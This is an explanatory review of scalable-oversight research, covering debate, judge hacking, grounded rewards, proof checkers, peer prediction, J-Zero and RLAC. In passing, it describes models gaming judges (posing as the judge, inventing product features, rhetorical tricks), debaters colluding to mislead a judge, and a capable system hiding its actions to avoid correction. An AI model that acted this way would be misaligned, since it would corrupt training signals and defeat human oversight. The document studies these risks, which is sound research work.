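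This is possible because a reward can be wrong in level and still be informative in its differences. With methods such as GRPO, an answer only has to beat its group's average, even if all the scores are too low. Suppose half the answers in a group are correct, and the judge becomes much harsher as the critic learns its tricks:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that the judge accepts | 90% | 30% |
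| Wrong answers that the judge accepts | 20% | 5% |
| Share of verdicts that are right | 85% | 62.5% |
| Average reward | 0.55 | 0.175 |
| Average push on a correct answer | +0.35 | +0.125 |
| Average push on a wrong answer | −0.35 | −0.125 |

In this made-up example, the judge ends up rejecting most correct answers, but a correct answer is still six times as likely to pass as a wrong one. Training therefore still moves the model toward correct answers, but less efficiently, because ties become more common. With one vote per answer, a group of two correct and two wrong answers would get four identical verdicts 44% of the time, up from 4%.

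Accepting wrong answers is a more dangerous error than rejecting correct ones. If the judge accepts 98% of correct answers and 95% of wrong ones, a correct answer earns only 0.03 more reward on average. A generator may then gain more from a trick that works on any answer, such as posing as the judge. Zhou found this in a model trained on its own judgments.

The example also shows that a lying critic is tolerable when its lies hurt wrong answers more than correct ones. In the experiment by Wells and colleagues, that difference seems to have been large enough for the proposer to learn from. With DeepMind's early critics, which had no word limit, it apparently wasn't, since accuracy collapsed. The two experiments used different models, problems and rules, and Wells and colleagues showed their main results for a single random seed, so nobody can yet predict which outcome will occur.

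### Comparing two solutions made matters worse

The DeepMind researchers also tried competition without debate. They showed the judge two solutions to the same problem and asked it to pick the better one. The chosen solution earned 1 and the other earned 0. The model hacked the judge faster in this setup than when the judge assessed one solution at a time, even though both versions used the same number of judgments. The researchers had hoped that the judge would find it easier to reject a wrong solution when it saw a correct one beside it.

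Tripathi and colleagues found that judges were easier to sway when they compared two answers directly, but their experiment involved no training. This result suggests the same is true during training, though it comes from a preliminary run without held-out problems and needs repeating. Together with the main experiment, it suggests that a rival answer can speed up judge hacking while a critique slows it down. The judge seems to benefit from what the opponent reveals about the solution rather than from having two solutions to compare.

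### Whether the critic has to learn

DeepMind's evidence suggests that the critic needs to improve for its critiques to help. In preliminary runs with critics that didn't learn, debate did no better than the judge alone, or did worse. The researchers concluded that training both sides together was essential.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, reached a different result with a cheaper method called best-of-N, which samples N answers and keeps the one the judge scores highest, instead of updating the model's weights. A larger N imitates stronger training. The group used 28 programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs. For each one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 rebuttals to every critique. Each problem took more than 50,000 calls to the model and cost about $500.

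On the programming problems, choosing the solutions that the judge liked best raised their win rate but lowered their accuracy. When the judge also read a critique, choosing the winners raised accuracy, and adding a rebuttal raised it further. Giving the solver more room to think, to match the length of the debate, didn't produce the same improvement. But choosing the most damaging of ten critiques, rather than a random one, made no detectable difference to accuracy.

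On the formal proofs, a rebuttal lowered accuracy, and extra thinking helped more than debate. The study was also too small to rule out a modest benefit from better critics. Best-of-N can only select from what the original model already writes, whereas reinforcement learning can develop new tricks over many steps. An untrained critic may therefore be good enough at first but fall behind later, which would explain why the two results differ. It is still unclear whether the opponent has to keep improving, as premise 3 assumes.

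### Whether a debate helps the judge

Research on whether debate helps judges has a longer history, with mixed results. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer hard reading questions. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debates between skilled people helped when the judge couldn't see the text, but debates between copies of GPT-4 didn't. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between language models could also help judges who couldn't see the text, and that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts. Kenton and colleagues found smaller and less consistent gains that year when judges could see everything the debaters could. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that much of the early benefit may therefore have come from debaters quoting the hidden text.

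Elasky and colleagues tested judges that could see the whole problem. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, in which the solver must find the rule behind a pattern of colored squares. A critic then agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. The baseline was consultancy, in which the first model argues for its solution unopposed.

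Each judge's score is its macro-F1, the average of how well it identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. A perfect judge scores 1. If 60% of the solutions are correct, a judge that approves all of them is right 60% of the time but scores only 0.375. The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the solution itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Score, consultancy | Score, debate | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
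|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.766 | 0.906 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.615 | 0.773 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 0.692 | 0.833 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 0.777 | 0.791 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programs | 0.741 | 0.739 | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped in the first three pairings and not in the last two. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critique as a claim to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarized the critique instead of checking it. Because these two differences occurred together, the five pairings can't show which matters more. The size of the benefit also depends on the prompt. With simpler instructions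 for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell from 14 percentage points to 7.

Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. In the successful pairings, they approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions than under consultancy, while rejecting about as many correct ones. Catching wrong solutions is more useful for training than approving more correct ones, because approving a wrong solution rewards the model for a mistake.

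An update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), added three pairings on mathematics and reported gains in five of eight pairings overall. In one of the new gains, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.682 after consultancy and 0.746 after debate, but 0.750 when it read only the solution. The one-sided argument in consultancy had misled the judge, so debate improved on consultancy but not on reading the solution alone. In the three original successes, however, debate beat reading the solution alone by 15 to 19 points.

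The judges' performance also depended heavily on whether the critic was right. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (the share of cases it classified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, which explains some of the drop. Even so, Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the judging was rubber-stamping, in which the judge goes through the steps of checking but follows the critic anyway.

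The critic was also free to agree, so this was not really a contest. A commenter on the update called the method a "scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with a helper, rather than adversarial debate. Further exchanges made no measurable difference. In the successful pairings, judges reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether or not they read the rebuttals. The study therefore supports giving a judge a good second opinion, but provides little evidence about whether the second model should be an opponent.

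### People as judges

Debate may help people more than it helps weak models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports 507 human judgments about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants first chose between a true statement and a false one. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then each argued for one of the statements, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn. Afterward, participants chose again.

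Among participants who heard both sides, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group, a single copy argued for one statement while participants asked it questions, and accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. This favors hearing both sides, but the evidence is thin because the researchers spread the 507 judgments over five setups, and only about 90 people took part in the main comparison. Those people also started below 50%, so random guessing the second time would probably have raised their accuracy. A group of that size would have about a 9% chance of reaching 57.6% or more by guessing.

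Combining several people's votes worked better. The accuracy of small groups that voted after reading a debate rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, and weighting the votes by confidence raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other didn't improve accuracy further. Individuals' confidence was also informative, as 74% of those who reported at least 75 out of 100 were right.

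Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. The much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These models knew many of the answers before the debate, so they had more correct answers to lose to a persuasive false argument. Debate also lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy, from 13.1% to 8.1%, when the researchers instructed it to start with a false belief about the topic.

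A second study of people, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), had less encouraging results. Its 369 participants each read a debate about a detective story and named the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as technical jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or repeated appeals to the first facts the reader had seen. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

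Speaking order mattered even more. People identified the culprit 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* had reduced this effect by having both debaters write at the same time and swapping the order of their arguments.

The study by Liu and colleagues probably overstates how well tricks would work in a real debate. They selected debates in which a trick had already swayed at least one AI judge. They rewrote only one side's arguments and left the other side's replies unchanged, so the opponent couldn't expose the trick. That matters because the 88 people who correctly identified the side using a trick chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. A trained opponent would have a reason to point out the trick but also to learn tricks of its own, and the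 study doesn't show which effect would be larger.

### When the judge falls far behind

These experiments don't show what happens as the debaters become much more capable than the judge. Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to predict this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025). They measured models' general ability by Chatbot Arena ratings and had many pairs of models play the judge and the debaters on questions with known answers. From the results, they fitted separate Elo ratings for skill in each role.

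Judges with higher Arena ratings were better at deciding debates, but debaters with higher Arena ratings were no better at misleading judges. Engels and colleagues expected this second result from a contest between two debaters. Persuasive skill presumably helps the honest side as much as the dishonest one. The findings are encouraging for debate because they mean developers can improve oversight by improving the judge.

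Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight through debate would succeed only 51.7% of the time at a gap of 400 Elo points in general ability. A judge tossing a coin would succeed 50% of the time, and the estimate approaches that level as the gap grows. The estimate already assumes that developers can bridge the gap with intermediate models, each overseen by a weaker one, and choose the best number of steps.

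Overseers' success rates were lower in three other oversight games than in debate, between 9.4% and 13.5%. One of these games was spotting deliberately hidden flaws in code. The raw percentages aren't comparable with debate's, because an overseer almost never succeeds by guessing in the other games.

These figures extrapolate from lines fitted to models current in early 2025. No one trained the models to debate, and the judges couldn't consult the debaters' source texts. DeepMind's later experiment shows that training can change the outcome, but the judge in that experiment solved 66.7% of the problems and the trained model reached only 74.7%. Nobody has trained debaters under a judge hundreds of Elo points below them.

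### What researchers haven't tried yet

The larger experiments also leave out the part of debate that the theory relies on most, which is splitting a claim repeatedly until the judge can check a single small step. Their debates consist of a solution, a critique and perhaps a rebuttal. DeepMind's judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, not whether the reasoning was. Because flawed reasoning can lead to a correct answer, the judge might still have to solve the problem after the critic found a flaw, which loses some of the advantage of settling a dispute by checking one step.

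In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models on a version of debate with splitting, the prover-estimator debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. Training produced either strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or uninformative behavior, rather than truthful answers. Guan and Hou blame a fundamental mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn in training. But their models had only a billion parameters, and before training the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. Good incentives therefore aren't enough for a weak model, but we still don't know what a capable one would learn.

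The experiments also haven't tested whether debaters would collude. The DeepMind researchers acknowledge that debate gives accurate rewards only if both models try to win. They start with models they expect not to collude, and hope training won't change that. If the two models already shared a hidden goal, they could agree to mislead the judge.

The largest gap in these experiments is training on tasks that have no hidden answer key, such as writing, research plans or advice. The DeepMind researchers could detect judge hacking because they used mathematics problems with known answers. Mathematics may also have made hacking harder, since a critic can point to a definite mistake. On a research plan, the critic may have only a plausible objection, and the generator may have a plausible reply. The researchers suggest starting with small models and replacing the answer key with a more powerful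 model that is kept out of the training. That would be a useful test for small models, but developers couldn't run it on their most capable model because they would have no stronger one to check it.

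## Training signals that need no opponent

Premise 5 is that once a model has overtaken its graders, only competition still separates better outputs from worse ones. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton accept most of the argument up to that point but reject this step. They agree that human judgment limits what a model can learn, but they think rewards should come from the world rather than from contests.

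They object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert decides whether an answer is good before anyone has acted on it. The model then can't learn a strategy that the expert underrates. A grounded reward comes from what happens after someone acts on the answer. Human feedback can be grounded too. Someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, while an expert who only reads the recipe is prejudging it.

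With a grounded reward, the grader doesn't have to understand the output. Suppose a lab wants a stronger alloy and rewards a model for the tensile strength of its designs. A machine pulls each sample apart and gives stronger samples a higher number, even if no metallurgist can explain why they are stronger. This absolute evaluation keeps working after the model becomes better than metallurgists at designing alloys.

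Silver and Sutton credit self-play with superhuman results in backgammon, chess and Go. But those games are closed problems with precisely defined rewards, and Silver and Sutton point out that agents trained this way never progressed to open-ended, real-world problems.

### Measurements can be gamed too

Reward hacking can happen even without a judge to fool, because a model can improve a measurement without providing what the measurement stands in for. A health assistant rewarded for lowering its user's resting heart rate could recommend beta blockers, which slow the heart without making anyone fitter. One rewarded for step counts would score just as well if the tracker recorded a dog's steps instead of the user's.

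Some of the signals Silver and Sutton list, such as sales and likes, are also close to opinions. El and Zou's simulated customers voted for sales pitches without being able to check the claims in them, and real customers often can't check such claims either. A model rewarded for sales could therefore learn to invent product features, as some of El and Zou's models did.

Silver and Sutton propose letting users guide the reward. A neural network would take the agent's interactions with the user and the world as input, then select and combine measurements to suit the user's goal. For the goal "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. If the user were unhappy with the results, the network would adjust the combination. The system would optimize the measurements from moment to moment and user satisfaction over the longer run.

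This would correct mistakes that the user notices, and judging results is usually easier than judging plans. But it helps only if some combination of the measurements is safe to optimize hard, and there may not be one. It also makes a person's opinion the final standard again. The most serious problem is that people can fix the reward after something goes wrong only if they can still correct the system. A system that plans well enough could anticipate the correction and hide what it is doing. Developers might therefore patch exploits successfully for years before the method fails on a system too capable to patch.

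That is a good reason to worry about grounded rewards, but it doesn't support premise 5, because models exploit contests too and a win rate is just as much a proxy for what people want.

### Experiments can take years

Grounded rewards can also be very slow. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that the company found with AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. The trial will show whether the drug works in patients, whatever experts thought of the idea, but far too slowly to guide a training run. It is also hard to tell from a single result which of the many decisions along the way were good.

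Simulation is faster than real experiments. Silver and Sutton suggest taking some measurements from a materials simulator, and giving agents a world model, a learned model that predicts the consequences of their actions. But any error in the simulator also affects the reward. A model trained hard against a simulator may find alloys that are strong only in simulation, much as policies find bad answers that a judge rates highly. Developers would still need real experiments to catch this, though far fewer.

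### Proofs that no one could have graded by opinion

When a task has exact rules, checkers avoid the delay. A proof checker such as Lean only tests whether each step follows from the definitions and axioms, so it can pass or fail proofs beyond the ability of any human mathematician.

Two results from late 2026 show how far this reaches. The first concerns two quantities that one can compute from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, they are

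determinant = ad − bc, permanent = ad + bc.

Larger tables have many more terms, but the only difference is still that the permanent has no minus signs. There is a fast way to compute the determinant. The conjecture VP ≠ VNP, open since the late 1970s, implies that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using additions and multiplications. Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI proofs of it on November 23, with versions for Lean. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's proof shows that the computation for an n × n table needs at least

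exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3)))

operations, while OpenAI's has the exponent 5/4 instead of 4/3. (The Ω means "at least some constant times".) A polynomial such as n³ equals exp(3 log n), so any power of log n above 1 eventually overtakes every polynomial.

The second result is a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by an internal OpenAI model, in papers dated December 4. The conjecture says that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere under a continuous correspondence also matches it under a smooth one, so a single exception refutes it. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean checked a proof that an exception exists. The checked theorem does not include the papers' further claim that there are infinitely many exceptions.

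The lead paper reaches the result by a different route from the Lean proof. Morrison (2026), who helped develop the mathematics behind the paper's route, noted in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* that this route had no Lean proof yet, "so maybe it is nonsense!", and started a project to write one. The joke shows how much mathematicians have come to rely on Lean's checker when the author is an AI.

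These results show what a checker can grade, but they don't show how the companies trained their models. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that Silver and Sutton describe, is a better example of training. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning with a formal proving system, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its reward came from the proving system, so it needed no opponent. A medal in a competition for school students isn't superhuman, but the November and December proofs show that the same kind of grader still works far beyond that level. Premise 5 is therefore false for formal mathematics.

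A checker returns only pass or fail, so if every attempt at a hard theorem fails, all the scores are equal and GRPO provides no training signal. A person or another model has to supply problems of the right difficulty, and an opponent could be useful for that. People also have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intend, since Lean would accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

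A proof checker also can't determine whether a theorem was worth proving. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Lance Fortnow ranks that result, for now, as the year's most important in theoretical computer science, but Lean would have accepted a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 just the same. A model rewarded only for the number of theorems it proves could keep earning reward by proving trivial ones.

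### Catching contradictions

A grader can sometimes detect a mistake without knowing the right answer. In 2023, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed testing superhuman models by looking for answers that can't all be correct. They found that a chess engine gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would get better and then worse, which a record can't do. An AI judge granted bail only after the researchers had added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

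Paleka and others later scored forecasters by how much money someone could make from their contradictions. Suppose a model gives rain tomorrow a 70% chance and no rain a 50% chance. If it will buy bets at those prices, a trader can sell it one bet on each outcome, each paying $1 if it wins, for a total of $1.20. Exactly one bet pays out, so the trader makes 20 cents whether or not it rains. The researchers found that forecasters with fewer contradictions also tended to be more accurate. The score can be computed immediately, even if the outcome won't be known for years.

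Consistency is a much weaker requirement than truth, though. A forecaster that gives every yes-or-no question a 50% chance will always have its probabilities for rain and no rain add up to 100%, but its forecasts are useless. A model trained to be consistent could become more accurate, or it could just learn to repeat its mistakes everywhere.

Majority voting, a simple form of consistency training, carries the same risk. A model answers a question many times, and each answer earns a reward if it matches the most common one. If nine of 16 attempts arrive at the same wrong number, training makes that number more likely. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) used as a baseline R-Zero, a system that learns this way from problems it writes itself. R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on mathematics, reasoning and instruction-following benchmarks from 44.9 to 49.6 in two rounds, but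 the score then declined. The model gained only 3.1 points on open-ended tasks, where two good answers rarely match.

### Paying for agreement that carries information

Peer prediction, a method from economics, rewards people for reports that nobody can verify. It pays a reporter for agreeing with others, but only for agreement beyond what they would get by always giving the same answer. For example, a rule proposed by Dasgupta and Ghosh in 2013 pays two reviewers 1 if their verdicts on the same item match, and subtracts 1 if their verdicts on two different items match.

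Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and two reviewers each judge an answer correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. If both report honestly, their verdicts on the same answer match when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Their verdicts on two different answers match half the time, so each reviewer earns 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18 on average. The last row of the table also assumes that half of the answers are long.

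| What the two reviewers do | Match on the same answer | Match on different answers | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| One is honest, the other always approves | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Both always approve | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both approve exactly the long answers | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

The first three rows show why the method is appealing. Approving everything earns nothing, and a reviewer with an honest partner does best by being honest too. No one needs to know which answers are correct. The reviewers aren't opponents, because they receive the same reward.

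The last row shows that reviewers can earn almost three times as much by agreeing on length as by being honest, because length is easy to see and they can agree on it perfectly. They don't have to conspire if both already treat length as a sign of quality. Copies of one model, or models trained on similar text, share many such habits. Zhou found this weakness in panels of judges, which accepted the same plausible-looking errors. Peer prediction would work best with reviewers who have different sources of information, which is hard to ensure when all of them are language models.

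### Ranking answers by how a model made them

If a fixed judge limits what a model can learn, developers could try to improve the judge during training, but new examples to teach it with are hard to find. Using the judge's own verdicts would reinforce its errors, and humans can supply verdicts only up to the human level. Chu and colleagues instead rank the answers in each pair by how the models produced them.

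J-Zero has three parts. A challenger writes tasks, a solver answers them, and a judge gives each answer a score. The challenger earns more when the solver scores badly, with penalties for repetitive or malformed tasks, while the solver earns the judge's score. After both have trained for a few steps, the judge learns from two kinds of pairs:

1. The solver and the challenger both answer the same task. The solver's answer counts as better, because the solver has practiced answering and the challenger hasn't.
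2. The solver answers a task in one go. It also answers smaller parts of the task, which the challenger then combines. The combined answer counts as better, because the parts are easier to get right.

The judge learns from these pairs with the same formula that RLHF uses to fit a reward model to people's choices. The second kind of pair matters most for the ceiling because it is meant to give the judge examples of better answers than the solver can yet write directly.

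The table shows average scores. The open-ended benchmarks cover general requests and creative writing, and other language models do the scoring on them.

| Method | 4B model, verifiable tasks | 4B model, open-ended tasks | 8B model, verifiable tasks | 8B model, open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 | 50.7 | 13.2 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 | 55.0 | 15.5 |
| J-Zero with a frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 | – | – |
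| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 | 58.6 | 23.4 |

On open-ended tasks, J-Zero gained 11.2 points with the smaller model and 10.2 with the larger. The most informative comparison is with a model trained against a frozen judge. For three rounds, that model improved almost as fast as full J-Zero, whose judge kept learning. It then leveled off, while full J-Zero kept improving through the tenth and last round. Premise 2 predicts roughly this limit for a judge, and Chu and colleagues got past it by training the judge.

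However, the frozen judge alone accounted for about 60% of the smaller model's improvement on open-ended tasks. The system started with this judge, an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters, twice as many as the solver. Two thirds of the open-ended gain came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval, where the score rose from 6.2 to 28.6. On the harder Arena-Hard prompts, the score rose only from 2.5 to 4.8.

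The assumed order of the answers was often wrong too. Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers in each pair. In the first round, Claude preferred the combined answer only 21% of the time, so most of those pairs trained the judge on the wrong order. The small solver was apparently too weak to benefit from splitting tasks up. Claude preferred the combined answer more than half the time from the fourth round on, and later 70% to 80% of the time. For pairs of the first kind, its agreement with the assumed order fell from 88% to about 66% as the tasks became hard for both models.

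This makes the method hard to rely on beyond human level. Whether splitting a task helps depends on the task and the model, and in this case a stronger judge was needed to tell. J-Zero also has an opponent, because the challenger gains when the solver does badly. But the challenger only chooses the tasks, so the solver never has to beat another answer, as premise 5 would require it to.

### Critics that don't have to grade

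Weak supervisors may give useful advice even when they can't grade reliably. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of models. The stronger model answered a question, the weaker one wrote a critique, and the stronger one revised its answer. The critic could suggest checking a missing condition without knowing the solution.

On 60 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, the weaker model solved 40% on its first attempt and the stronger one 72%. With critiques from the weaker model, the stronger one solved 75%, or 45 problems instead of 43. The gain was much larger on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, where first-attempt accuracy rose from 62% to 72%.

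Bad critiques lowered the stronger model's score on difficult science questions. It got at least one of 16 attempts right 84% of the time without critiques and 90% with them. When the researchers reused critiques that had earlier turned a right answer into a wrong one, wherever such a critique existed, the figure fell to 83%. On IFEval, though, critiques chosen this way still raised the figure from 78% to 88%. Some of that gain probably comes from having a second try, with or without good advice. Letting the stronger model revise its answers with no critique would have separated the two effects.

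Jin and colleagues also trained models on the critiques. They kept a critique if the revised answer was correct and the advice scored as relevant on a rubric. They then trained the model to answer without the critique as it would have answered with it. Average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 science questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of the last round of training.

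The filter is the main limitation. Weak critics can improve a strong model's answers without grading them, but the researchers still needed another way to tell which answers were correct, so that they could keep only the critiques that led to those answers. If a model exceeds its graders, it may be working on problems where no one can tell which answers are correct. The researchers could drop the filter and assume that a revised answer is better than the original, as J-Zero assumes for combined answers, but the harmful critiques show that this assumption can fail.

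### An adversary that chooses what to check

Many outputs have parts that a checker could verify one by one, but too many to check them all. A program, for example, may need to work on infinitely many inputs. An opponent can help by pointing out which parts to check, leaving the checker to decide whether they are correct. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two models this way in *RLAC* (reinforcement learning with adversarial critic).

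1. A generator writes a biography or a program.
2. A critic names one thing that it expects to be wrong, such as a date, or an input on which the program will fail.
3. An outside validator checks that one thing. If it is wrong, the critic earns 1 and the generator 0. If it is right, the generator earns 1 and the critic 0.

Let R(a, c) be 1 if output a passes check c, and 0 if it fails. An output is completely correct only if it passes every check, which means that

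min over c of R(a, c) = 1.

The critic has to find that minimum. If the critic were perfect, a generator could win only by making no mistakes, even though the validator would run just one check per output.

RLAC raised the share of correct claims in an 8-billion-parameter model's eight-sentence biographies from 65% to 89%. Checking every claim during training gave 87% and took 439,000 checks, compared with 77,000 for RLAC. Training with a learned reward model, without checking any claims, gave 72%. The gains in programming were smaller. RLAC averaged 53.2 across benchmarks, compared with 52.3 for training with a fixed set of tests and 50.8 before training, but it used 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000.

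Wu and colleagues also removed one part of the system at a time, using a 4-billion-parameter model and the biographies:

| Version | Correct claims per biography | Wrong claims per biography | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 12.1 | 62% |
| Random verdicts from the validator | 19.8 | 12.8 | 61% |
| Critic that doesn't learn | 17.8 | 3.8 | 83% |
| Full system | 21.6 | 4.8 | 82% |

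With random verdicts, every contest still had a winner, but the model ended up slightly worse than it had started. Competition therefore did not help without a reliable check. With a frozen critic and a reliable check, training removed most of the model's errors, but the model also made fewer correct claims than before. With the learning critic, it made more correct claims and fewer wrong ones. In the programming experiments, the frozen critic's success rate at exposing real bugs fell from 42% to 34% as the generator adapted, while the learning critic's stayed above 39%. These results support premise 3, because the opponent had to keep improving to remain useful.

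The validator for biographies was FactScore, which uses a language model to compare claims with Wikipedia. It is therefore more like a language-model judge that can consult Wikipedia than a formal proof checker such as Lean. FactScore also supplied the final scores, so some of the improvement could come from learning its quirks. The method that checked every claim had the same advantage, so the comparison between the two methods is fair.

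RLAC's critic points to a possible flaw, as the opponent does in debate, but it gains nothing from being persuasive. The critic loses if the claim it disputes turns out to be true.

### Tasks that only a judge can grade

Whether a task needs an opponent depends largely on which of these signals it offers. The table sorts some example tasks by the best signal available for each.

| Task | Signal that needs no opponent | What the signal misses |
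|---|---|---|
| Proving a given theorem | Proof checker | Whether the theorem matters |
| Writing a program to a specification | Tests, possibly chosen by a critic | Needs that the specification leaves out |
| Designing a stronger alloy | Laboratory measurement | Cost, safety and anything else not measured |
| Finding a drug | Clinical trial | Nothing essential, but it takes years |
| Forecasting | The outcome, with consistency checks until then | Errors that fit together, until the outcome is known |
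| Summarizing research | Checks of each claim against its source | Whether the summary picked the right claims |
| Choosing which research to pursue | None that arrives in time | – |
| Planning how to control future AI systems | None that is safe to wait for | – |

For the last two tasks, nobody can define success in advance in a way that a program could check. The consequences come too late to train on, or would be too harmful or expensive to discover by trial and error. Even when they arrive, it may be impossible to tell whether a different plan would have done better, since nobody can go back and try it. Much policy advice and most philosophy have the same problems.

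Parts of such work can still be checked. In a research proposal, a critic could pick out a doubtful figure for a validator to look up, and a consistency check could find two conflicting assumptions. But a proposal can cite every figure correctly, have no contradictions and still lead to ten wasted years of research. Someone has to form an opinion on whether the research is worth doing, and peer prediction, weak critics and a judge that keeps learning can at best make that opinion better informed.
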